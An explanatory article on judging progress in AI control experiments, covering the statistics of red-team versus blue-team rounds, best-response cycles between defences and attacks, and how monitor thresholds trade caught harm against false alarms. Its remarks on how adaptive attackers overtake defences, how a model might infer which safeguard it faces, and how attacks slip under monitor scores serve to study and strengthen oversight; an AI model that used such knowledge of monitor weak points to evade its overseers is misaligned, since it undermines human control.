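The last two rows differ in shape because a fixed set of attacks soon stops exposing new weaknesses in the defence. An adaptive attacker keeps finding them, so the defence improves more slowly and less evenly, but for longer. Over the whole series, it cuts successful attacks by an average of about 22% a round.

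A large total gain can still leave a weak defence. In *RvB* (2026), the share of attacks that the blue team stopped rose from 0% to 45% over four rounds, but more than half still got through at the end. False alarms stayed low. The later defences also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, unlike the 2019 detector after its third retraining.

The defence does not always come out ahead either. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes three 12-round runs in which the attacker learned faster than the defender. The attacker's median success rate rose from 4.2% over its first three updates to 40.1% over its last three.

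### Scores from inside the contest

Most of these series were recorded during training, when each side's score depends on how good its opponent is at that moment. This can make the weaker of two defences look stronger. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the agent trained against fixed attacks finished training with an attack success rate of 0%, compared with 3.2% for the agent trained against an adaptive attacker. The order reversed on the final test, where attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the first agent and 4.2% against the second. Two sets of adaptive attacks not used in training succeeded against the second agent 8.1% and 12.4% of the time, up from 3.2% in its last training round.

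A defender's score can also understate its progress. In the training run that *CoER* (2026) describes, the defender's average reward fell from 0.302 to 0.186. Yet the current attacker succeeded less often against the current defender than against earlier versions of it, by 5.5 percentage points in the first third of the run and 4.3 in the last third. The defender had improved, but so had the attacker. A defender's own measure of learning can be just as uninformative. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which this measure was perfect from round 8 to round 12, while 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded at the end.

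Man and colleagues tested every version of the defence against the same set of attackers, so changes in the attackers can't explain the differences between versions. However, the series comes from a single run and used the 65 pairs of tasks on which the guardrail had trained. On new tasks, the gain from the rounds was smaller. With one combination of agent and guardrail model, attacks succeeded 95.0% of the time with no guardrail, 39.3% with the guardrail before any rounds, and 31.1% after all of them. Nearly nine-tenths of the total fall came from adding the initial guardrail. The rounds contributed 8.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 when the researchers trained the guardrail against an attacker that never changed.

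A simpler guardrail that had been through no rounds of attack and defence was about as safe as the trained one, with attacks succeeding 30.3% of the time. But under attack, the agent completed 58.6% of its ordinary tasks with the simpler guardrail, compared with 68.4% with the trained one.

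## How large must a gain be to exceed chance?

The attack success rates of the simpler guardrail and the trained one differed by less than a percentage point, so a second run could reverse their order. Larger gaps are harder to judge by eye. A safety score comes from a limited number of attacks, and a new set of the same kind would give a somewhat different score even if neither team changed anything.

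### The margin of error

The standard error (SE) measures how far a score typically strays for this reason. For a share p of n independent attacks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). On 100 attacks, a safety score of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and a score of 95% has a standard error of 2.2 points. When the two scores come from separate sets of attacks, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is 3.7 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured value. If we repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true value.

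A rise from 90% to 95% on two independent sets of 100 attacks is a gain of 5 points, plus or minus 7. The new safeguards could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 12 points better. With 1,000 attacks in each set, the same rise is 5 points plus or minus 2, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

If the measured gain is exactly 5 points, the confidence interval excludes zero with about 210 attacks per version. But a true gain of 5 points will be measured as less than 5 about half the time, so a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 430 attacks per version. The same chance of detecting a rise from 96% to 98% requires about 1,140 per version. Gains tend to be small in late rounds, so those rounds need the most attacks.

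In the guardrail series by Man and colleagues, the first gain was 14.5 points and the second was 3.8. If each of the five attackers ran once on each of the 65 pairs of tasks, every version of the guardrail was tested against 325 attacks. Treating those attacks as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 points. The first gain is well above that margin, and the second is below it.

### Same tasks and related tasks

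That calculation does not account for every guardrail having faced the same tasks, which should make the comparison more precise. Some tasks are easier to defend than others, which raises or lowers both scores together. Only the tasks where the two versions get different results affect the comparison.

Suppose two versions face the same 100 tasks, and the old one fails on 10 and the new one on 5. Without pairing the results task by task, the margin of error around the 5-point gain is 7.3 points. With pairing, it shrinks to 4.3 points if the new version fixed five tasks and broke none, or to 5.8 points if it fixed seven and broke two. Pairing doesn't help if the two sets of failures are unrelated. The red team can write new attacks for the new version without invalidating the comparison, as long as the underlying tasks stay the same.

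Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes pairing as a "free" reduction in noise and recommends it wherever practical. A paired test must still be large. In one of his examples, with moderately correlated scores, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes 969 questions.

Running each task several times also helps detect smaller gains, because a model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten could lower the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. However, repeated runs don't count as separate tasks, so running 100 tasks ten times each still gives a sample of 100 tasks.

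Related tasks cause the same problem less obviously. Twenty variations on one task may all succeed or fail together, but the ordinary formula treats them as twenty independent results. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for how similar the results are within each group. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. A correction that large would widen the margin on our two sets of 1,000 attacks from 2 points to 7, the same as for 100 independent attacks.

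Attack-and-defence records often contain many battles from only a few scenarios. Jain and colleagues, for example, tested an added paragraph of instructions in 540 battles, but these covered only six scenarios. The battles give a good estimate of how much the paragraph helped in those six, but for predicting its effect in a new scenario, the effective sample size is closer to six than to 540.

### Perfect scores and small tests

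No successful attacks in 100 attempts looks like complete safety. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, treat the same problem in small medical trials where no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no cases in n attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 attempts the limit is 2.95%, so an attack that works about 3% of the time could still have failed every time. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. (A two-sided 95% interval is a little more cautious and puts the limit at 3.6%.)

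The limit is 2.3% for the 129 browser scenarios in which no attack got past Claude Opus 5 and its extra safeguards. A team would need about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to support a claim that fewer than one attack in 1,000 succeeds.

The ordinary formula instead gives a standard error of zero at a score of 100%, so the interval has no width, as if the team had proved that no attack could ever succeed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give this as one reason among several not to use the formula in small evaluations. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent measurements roughly follow a bell curve. This approximation can be poor when there are few measurements.

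Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over true scores spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the formula does worse near the ends of the scale, where good safety scores lie. For a true safety score of 95% and 100 attacks, the interval contains the true score only about 88% of the time.

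For a single score, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every possible true score as equally likely, then updates on the results. The Wilson interval contains every possible true score that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the standard error calculated for each one. It never extends past 100%, and it keeps a sensible width when no attack succeeds.

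| Safety score on 100 attacks | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.1% to 95.9% | 82.6% to 94.5% |
| 95% | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% |
| 98% | 95.3% to 100.7% | 93.0% to 99.4% |
| 100% | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the ordinary formula works on tests with thousands of questions, but they argue that nobody knows in advance how many are enough and that the better methods are about as easy to use. The choice of method makes little difference to the first example here. For the rise from 90% to 95%, an interval built from Wilson limits runs from −2.6 to 13.0 points, and the ordinary interval runs from −2.3 to 12.3.

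There is less agreement about paired comparisons. Bowyer and colleagues favour a Bayesian method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case results and better control of false positives. This method slightly adjusts the counts before applying the ordinary formula. Both papers warn against the bootstrap, a popular technique that estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass-or-fail data, no bootstrap method reached its stated accuracy, even with 100 items.

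To test whether two versions differ at all, Arawjo recommends a variant of McNemar's test, which the 20-round study also used. For the cleanest paired result described earlier, with five tasks fixed and none broken, the test gives p = 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the Bonett-Price interval for the same result runs from −0.1 to 9.9 points, which just includes zero. Since two sound methods disagree, 100 tasks are too few to settle whether the versions differ.

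### The luckiest of ten defences

These intervals assume that the team tested one new version and reported whatever score it got. In practice, a blue team may try several versions and publish the best. Suppose it builds ten defences, each with a true safety of 90%, and tests each on a separate set of 100 attacks. The best of the ten will score between 94% and 95% on average. Any single defence has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 45%. If the old version also had a true safety of 90% and scored 90%, the best new one would appear to be 4 or 5 points safer purely by chance.

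Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Its expected size is the standard error times a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the factor as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For ten candidates it is about 1.54, so a standard error of 3 points gives an expected curse of 4.6 points. The exact figure is slightly lower, because scores near the top of the scale have less room to rise than to fall. With 1,000 attacks per defence, the curse shrinks to about 1.5 points. It also shrinks if all ten defences face the same attacks, because they then share some of their luck.

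If the defences differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real, but that part may be small when the test is small. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and picked the rewrite in each batch that scored highest on 16 questions. When tested on other questions, the winners kept between 1% and 51% of their measured lead over the batch average, depending on the model and the task.

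Identical models can receive different scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, entered two copies of the same model in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that could test both in private and publish only the better score would have gained four places without improving the model.

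Comparing many versions with one another also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Chandrahas (2026, *evalci*) reanalysed the results of nine language models on a well-known knowledge test, correcting for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

The red team's choices bias the score in the opposite direction. Suppose it tries ten attacks, each of which truly works 10% of the time, on 100 tasks apiece. The most successful will appear to work about 15% of the time. If the team reports that result, the defence will look 85% safe when it is 90% safe. Picking the strongest attack is still right if the aim is to measure worst-case safety, but it is a mistake to report the same score that was used to pick it.

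We can't assume that the two biases cancel, because their sizes depend on how many versions each team tried and how many tasks it used, and a report may omit both numbers. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, offer a correction that gives valid confidence intervals for the selected version, but it requires the results for the versions that weren't selected. Rerunning the chosen defence and attack on tasks that weren't used to choose them is simpler.

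### Reusing the same tasks

The winner's curse can build up over several rounds. A blue team changes its safeguards, tests them on the same tasks as before, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. Each accepted change may have raised the score partly through luck, and that part of the gain stays in the score in later rounds.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a study with a design fixed in advance. Small language models rewrote their own instructions over many rounds, proposing four versions each round, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a reused set of questions. They also scored the results on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used. With 16 questions in the reused set, the final score on the reused set was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out score. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

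The results were worst when there was little left to improve. In a follow-up, a newer model started from instructions that were already good. On two tasks, loops that reused 16 questions showed gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points, while the held-out scores changed by −2.2 and 0.0. A blue team in a late round may be in much the same position, where its safeguards already work fairly well, most changes have little effect or do some harm, and some of the few that appear to help do so only by chance.

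Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but these did not improve the final results over whole runs. Testing the starting version and a late version on 64 fresh questions worked better. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. An error of 5.7 points is still as large as many real gains, so a held-out set needs to be large as well as fresh.

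Researchers have argued for over a decade about how much harm reusing a test set does. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, where scores on the reused test set were often higher than scores on a set used only once. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offered an algorithm for reusing a held-out set safely. In theory, an analyst who adjusts each attempt to the last result can overfit (fit the quirks of one test set) after relatively few tries.

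Repeated use of large public benchmarks has led to less overfitting than the theory suggested. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that hundreds of published results used one image test set of 50,000 examples, yet the best models also did well on newly collected images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred Kaggle contests that found little sign of substantial overfitting.

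Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) most directly measured how much tuning on the test set raises accuracy, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models and chose training settings in two ways, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set itself. Using the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on a standard image benchmark and by roughly 1 to 1.5 points on two smaller ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Both methods often picked the same settings, and in those cases there was no gain.

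This is reassuring for large benchmarks but much less reassuring for control experiments. Fregonara and colleagues tried 30 random settings per run without using earlier results to choose later settings, and they warn that a search that does use earlier results could overfit more. They also drew their data from pools of thousands of examples. A blue team may have only about a hundred tasks, and it reads the successful attacks before changing anything. The small reused sets in Hu and Tang's study are probably the better guide, although that study tested written instructions rather than safeguards around an agent.

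Held-out tasks correct for both selection and reuse if the teams fix the defence and the attack before they look at the results. The old and new versions both need held-out scores, because comparing a new held-out score with an old development score mixes two sets of tasks. The held-out tasks should also come from different groups from the development tasks, because a defence that has overfitted to the development tasks may still do well on variations of them. If a team checks its held-out score after every round and changes course when the score drops, the held-out set becomes another development set.

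### What to report

Adding more held-out tasks cannot make a comparison between two different measures valid. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) discuss a published comparison in which one attack method counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the other got only one response. Experimenters should therefore report how many attempts they allowed per task in each round and confirm that the number stayed the same.

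Errors by the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort a gain, especially when attack success rates are low. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If better safeguards halve the true rate from 4% to 2%, the measured rate falls by only about one-fifth, from 8.4% to 6.7%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each system, because a judge may make different errors on each. If the judge is an AI model, Arawjo advises having people label a random sample of the results and using their labels to correct the estimates. High overall agreement between the model and the people isn't enough, since in his simulations it could occur alongside many false positives.

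For the gain itself, Chandrahas suggests a compact format that gives the difference, its 95% interval, a paired p-value and the number of items. A control experiment needs a few more details. An invented example might read:

On 400 unrelated held-out tasks, with one attempt per task, safety rose 5.0 points, from 90% to 95% (95% interval 2.2 to 7.8, paired p < 0.001). The new version stopped 26 attacks that had beaten the old one and let through 6 that the old one had stopped. The blue team had chosen the new version from ten candidates, and the red team had chosen its attack from eight, both using other tasks.

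Usefulness scores and false-alarm rates for both versions need the same treatment, because chance can hide a real drop in usefulness as easily as it can produce an apparent gain in safety. Publishing the result of every attempt, labelled by task and group, would also let readers redo the calculation with a different method, including the paired comparison, which they can't recover from two percentages.

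## Can every round show a gain while the worst case stays the same?

A gain can pass every statistical test and still leave the worst case unchanged. The tests show that a new defence does better against a particular attack, but the red team may then switch to another. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains both how a series of real gains can lead back to the starting point and when progress lasts.

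### Three defences and three attacks

We can treat the contest as a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. The blue team picks a defence and the red team picks an attack, and the two choices together determine a safety score that the blue team wants to raise and the red team wants to lower. In the invented example below, each defence does very well against one attack, fairly well against another and badly against the third.

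| Defence | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| B | 95% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 70% | 95% | 40% | 40% |

A best response is the option that does best against the other side's current choice. Suppose the blue team starts with defence A against attack 1, and the score is 40%. Its best response is B, which raises the score to 95%. The red team answers with attack 2, and the score falls back to 40%. The blue team switches to C (95%), the red team to attack 3 (40%), the blue team to A (95%) and the red team to attack 1 (40%). After six rounds, the teams have returned to defence A and attack 1.

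Every blue move records a real gain of 55 points, because the new defence stops more of the attacks it was chosen to stop. After 100 rounds, the blue team's 50 gains would add up to 2,750 points, but worst-case safety would still be 40%, as it was for every earlier defence.

The blue team can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among its options at random with fixed probabilities. If it uses A, B and C a third of the time each, and the red team can't tell which one it is facing, its average score against attack 1 is (40 + 95 + 70)/3, or about 68%. The average is the same against the other two attacks, because the same three scores appear in a different order, so the blue team is guaranteed about 68% on average. No other mixture guarantees more, because a red team that also chooses evenly at random holds each defence to that same average. The value of the game is this score,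 which the blue team can guarantee and the red team can hold it to.

Adding a fourth defence, D, which scores 75% against every attack, raises the value of the game to 75%, and the blue team no longer needs to randomize. D has by far the best worst case of the four, but a team that looks only at the latest attack will never choose it, because it comes second against every attack. Such a team would pick B against attack 1, C against attack 2 and A against attack 3, each of which scores 95%.

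### Three ways to score a round

How much progress a record shows depends on which attacks the experimenters use to calculate the score. The table covers the same contest, with D as an alternative in the last row.

| Blue team's move | Score against the last attack | Lowest score against all attacks so far | Score against a new best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| From B to C | 95% | 70% | 40% |
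| From C to A | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| From A to B again | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| To D, at any point | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Scoring against the last attack never reveals the problem. Scoring against every old attack and reporting the most damaging result does, but only once the red team has used all three attacks. Until then, the score is too high. Only scoring against a new best response gives the true worst case from the start. It also takes the most work of the three methods, because the red team has to attack the new defence before anyone records a score.

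The scoring rule also affects which defence the blue team builds. After attacks 1 and 2, the lowest score is 70% for C and 75% for D, so a team that judges each defence by its lowest score would choose D before seeing attack 3. A team that averages over past attacks would still prefer C, by 82.5% to 75%, and would switch to D one blue move later.

The best response is easy to read off a three-by-three table, but finding it exactly in a large game may take an impractical amount of computation. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues therefore trained an opponent to find a fixed player's weaknesses, and it learned to exploit even a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. A red team in a control experiment also approximates the best response, so a score against it gives an upper limit on worst-case safety, as with the adaptive attacks on Gemini.

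### Finding a cycle in the record

In a real experiment, the defences don't come labelled A, B and C. The blue team sees a series of new versions and may not notice that the fourth behaves just like the first. Testing every version of the defence against every version of the attack, as Man and colleagues did for their guardrail, can bring this to light. Two laps of the example produce this table:

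| | Red 1 | Red 2 | Red 3 | Red 4 | Red 5 | Red 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue 1 | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Blue 2 | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue 3 | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Blue 4 | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Blue 5 | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue 6 | 70% | 95% | 40% | 70% | 95% | 40% |

The contests that took place fill only the main diagonal, where every score is 40%, and the cells just below it, where every score is 95%. The other cells show the cycle. Scores in the Red 1 column go from 40% to 95% to 70% and back to 40%, whereas they would rise and stay high if the defence were making lasting progress. Equal scores form diagonal bands across the table.

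Researchers who evolve competing computer programs have used such tables since the 1990s. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested how well the tables work by evolving two populations of rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Diagonal bands appeared, and a full cycle took about 40 generations. Of the 22 published tables they found in earlier work, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork. None had regular bands. A patchwork can come from irregular cycling or from random drift, so Cartlidge and Bullock advise also looking at what the players do.

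Robots have produced similar results. Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, asked whether evolving the two together leads to an arms race in which both keep improving. Lecture slides from EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, describe a test of such robots against the best opponents from all earlier generations. The robots improved somewhat in the first 20 generations, then showed signs of reusing old strategies. Some robots from after generation 50 could lose to opponents from 30 generations earlier. One remedy in EPFL's course material is to select robots by their results against a random sample of past champions, and about ten champions are enough to produce steady progress.

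### When taking turns leads to lasting progress

Alternating improvement works well when a game is transitive, meaning that each player has a single level of strength and the stronger player does better. In such a game, a defence that improved against one attack would improve against all attacks. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other. Their proof covers games in which both sides choose from the same set of players, which is not the case in a control experiment. The distinction is still useful because a recorded gain may combine general improvement with an advantage that the next attack will cancel.

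Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* that if each side always has a single best response and answers only the other's last move, the teams either settle or cycle forever. They settle if they reach a defence and an attack that are best responses to each other, which always happens when both players want the same outcome. A zero-sum game with n options per side and random scores has at most one such stopping point, and the chance that it has one is (n!)²/(2n − 1)!. This is 30% with three options per side, 4% with five and about 0.01% with ten. Even when a stopping point exists, the teams can still get caught in a cycle.

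Real defences and attacks aren't random, so those percentages are only a baseline. But cycles also make it harder for players with more sophisticated ways of learning to settle on a strategy. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, simulated six learning rules in 1,000 random games with 20 options per side. The size of a game's best-response cycles accounted for more than three-quarters of the variation in how often each rule failed to settle.

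Retraining a model on the latest successful attacks can create a cycle too. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) analysed a simple classifier that sorts examples into two groups by adding up weighted pieces of evidence. An attacker can shift each piece by a limited amount, which is enough to make weak evidence point the wrong way. Retraining then flips the sign of its weights, the attacker shifts the evidence in the other direction, and the next retraining flips the weights back. Balcan and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a large enough amount of weak evidence, the process never settles. Ignoring the weak evidence altogether would be a stable solution, but like defence D, it never looks best against the latest attack.

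### Learning from the whole history

A team can escape the cycle by responding to everything its opponent has done. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, each side chooses its best response as if the opponent would pick at random from all its past moves. After one cycle of the example, the record contains each attack once. Against that record, D scores 75% and the other three defences each score 68%, so the blue team would choose D.

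Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to the value of any finite zero-sum game. The averages over all rounds converge, but the latest move may keep changing. In rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle forever, staying with each option for longer and longer, while the overall shares approach one-third each. To get the guarantee, a blue team in that position would have to deploy a random mixture of its past defences rather than only the newest version.

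Convergence can also be very slow. The remaining gap is the total amount the two sides could gain by switching to best responses. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that after t rounds this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so that halving it takes at most about four times as many rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) disproved this for games where ties between equally good moves can be broken in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, then found a game with ten options per side and no ties after the first move in which halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds.

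Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) have since proved in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no such multiple holds for all games. In their example with 76 options per side, halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. These games were built to be difficult, and ordinary rock-paper-scissors converges at Karlin's rate under suitable starting conditions. But control experiments usually last only a few rounds, so a proof about what eventually happens gives little reassurance about their results.

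In some of the training records described earlier, including the 2019 study of offensive messages, the researchers used half of this method. They retrained the defence on all past attacks, while the attackers responded only to its latest version. This may help explain why full cycles are hard to find in those records.

### Building up a list of options

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced another approach, the double-oracle method, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003). It keeps a list of defences and a list of attacks. At each step, it works out the best mixture for each side using only the listed options. It then looks through all the possible options for each side's best response to the other's mixture, adds any new ones to the lists, and repeats. It stops when there is nothing new to add. Starting from A and attack 1, the example takes six steps:

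| Step | Blue team's mixture | Listed attacks | Score against listed attacks | Guarantee against all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | B | 1 | 95% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% A, 35% B | 1, 2 | 59% | 59% |
| 4 | 31% B, 69% C | 1, 2 | 78% | 49% |
| 5 | A, B and C equally | 1, 2, 3 | 68% | 68% |
| 6 | D | 1, 2, 3 | 75% | 75% |

The method finds D, but the guarantee does not rise at every step. Between steps 3 and 4, the score against the listed attacks rises by 18 points while the guarantee drops by 10. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) points out this weakness and offers a version of the method that avoids it by choosing the mixture with the best guarantee against every possible attack. At step 4, that mixture would be equal parts A, B and C, with a guarantee of 68%.

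McMahan and colleagues prove that the method reaches the value of the game if both sides have a finite number of options and can find exact best responses. This holds because, in the worst case, the lists grow until they contain every option. In their tests, where a robot chose a path to avoid hidden sensors, the method needed only 14 to 47 steps. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that in some games the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description.

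The method also bounds the value before it finishes. At step 4, the blue team can guarantee 49%, and the red team can hold every available defence to at most 78% by mixing attacks 1 and 2, so the value lies between 49% and 78%. A control experiment could report a similar range, but the lower limit would be valid only if the red team had found the best response.

### Where the comparison with a game breaks down

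A mixed strategy's guarantee depends on keeping the chosen defence secret. The red team may know the probabilities, but if it learns which defence is in use before it chooses an attack, the guarantee falls from 68% back to 40%. McMahan and colleagues assume that the robot can't detect the sensors, but an AI model inside a set of safeguards might be able to work out which ones it faces. D's 75% is the same whether or not the red team knows which defence is in use.

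The example also assumes that the blue team can use only one defence at a time, but real safeguards can often run together. If A, B and C all ran at once, and an attack had to get past all three, the score would be at least 95% against each attack and there would be no cycle. A cycle occurs only if fixing one weakness reopens another. This could happen if the blue team must keep false alarms below a fixed limit, and so has to be more lenient about one kind of action when it gets stricter about another. The safety scores also don't measure usefulness, and D might stop more ordinary work than the other defences.

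A larger difference is that the teams don't have a complete table. Suppose the red team has found only attacks 1 and 2. C scores higher than A against both (70% to 40% and 95% to 70%), so the blue team might reasonably discard A. If the red team then finds attack 3, A would score 95% against it and C only 40%. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that it is always possible that a player who looks worse than another belongs to a cycle nobody has fully observed. D's 75% guarantee also covers only the three attacks in the table, and a fourth might defeat D every time.

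## Why do gains level off?

If the red team never finds that fourth attack, defence D will score 75% every round, and the experimenters will see only a plateau, a stretch of rounds in which the score no longer rises measurably. A plateau has at least four possible causes. The test may be too small to show further gains. The people who review the monitor's alarms may have no time to review more. The labels, which record whether each outcome was harmful, may contain errors. Finally, the red team may have run out of ideas.

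### Telling the causes apart

Steady progress can be hard to see in a small test. Suppose each round halves the attack success rate, from 8% to 4%, then to 2% and 1%. In a test of 100 attacks, the expected number of successes would be 8, 4, 2 and 1, and chance variation can easily exceed the later differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting each halving, a team would need about 550 attacks per version for the drop from 8% to 4%, 1,140 for the next and 2,300 for the last. Once no attack succeeds, the score can't rise, and only a larger test can lower the upper limit on the true success rate.

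Label errors can limit the highest score a defence can reach. If a judge wrongly counts 20 harmless outcomes as harm in a test of 1,000 attacks, even a perfect defence scores 98%. If the failures the judge counts fall from 200 to 40 over the rounds, those 20 errors grow from a tenth of the total to half, so they matter most in late rounds. Label errors can also change which defence scores higher. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) lists wrong human labels among the known causes of distorted model rankings.

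Each cause has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test too small | Run many more attacks of the same kind on both versions | A gain appears |
| Fixed review capacity | Rerun the same attacks and allow more reviews | Reviewers catch more attacks |
| Label errors | Have people read the remaining failures | Many turn out to be harmless |
| Exhausted red team | Bring in new attackers with different methods | The attack success rate goes up |

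Only an exhausted red team can make a weak defence look finished when the test is otherwise sound. A small test gives a wide confidence interval, so readers can see that the result is uncertain. Limited review capacity lets a known share of attacks through. Labelling harmless outcomes as harm makes a defence look worse than it is. A judge can also miss real harm, but the human check of a random sample described earlier should reveal that. When the red team has run out of ideas, however, the score may be high, the interval narrow and every label correct even if the defence is weak. It is therefore unclear whether the plateau at the end of the 20-round study reflects a strong defence or an exhausted red team.

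### How much harm a fixed number of reviews can catch

A monitor typically gives each action a suspicion score, and someone reviews the actions that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the monitor stricter.

Standard detection theory shows how quickly false alarms then multiply. Assume that the scores of harmless actions follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve and that the scores of harmful actions follow another of equal width, centred higher up the scale. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

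d′ = z(share of harm caught) + z(1 − false-alarm rate)

z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions at a 1% false-alarm rate has a d′ of z(0.90) + z(0.99) = 1.282 + 2.326 = 3.608. To catch 95%, the blue team must set the threshold 1.645 standard deviations below the harmful centre, which is 3.608 − 1.645 = 1.963 above the harmless centre. About 2.5% of harmless actions score above that threshold, so the false-alarm rate is about 2.5%. To catch 99%, the team must lower the threshold to 1.282 above the harmless centre, which raises the false-alarm rate to 10%.

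The last column of the table is for a better monitor, with a d′ of 4.65.

| Harm caught | False-alarm rate | Needless reviews per 10,000 harmless actions | The same with the better monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 100 | 4 |
| 95% | 2.5% | 250 | 13 |
| 99% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

A team with time to review 100 of every 10,000 harmless actions can't get past 90% with the original monitor, however many rounds it plays. Time for 200 reviews would raise the share to 94%, and time for 400 would raise it to about 97%.

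Changing the threshold leaves both curves where they are, so the share of harm caught and the false-alarm rate always rise or fall together. A better monitor moves the curves further apart. With a d′ of 4.65, it catches 99% of harm, up from 90%, with the same 100 needless reviews. A record of rounds should therefore give the share of harm caught at the same false-alarm rate in every round.

The red team can narrow the gap between the curves again. If a new kind of attack scores one standard deviation lower on average, the original monitor catches only 61% of those attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Real scores may not follow normal curves, and the results at the 99% end depend heavily on the shape of the tails. A team would need to measure its own monitor at several thresholds before relying on figures like these.

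### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Reviewers care less about the false-alarm rate than about the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how common harmful actions are. Suppose a system takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. At the 90% setting, the original monitor flags 9 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones, so about 92% of its alarms are false. At the 99% setting, it flags an average of 9.9 harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99% of its alarms are false.

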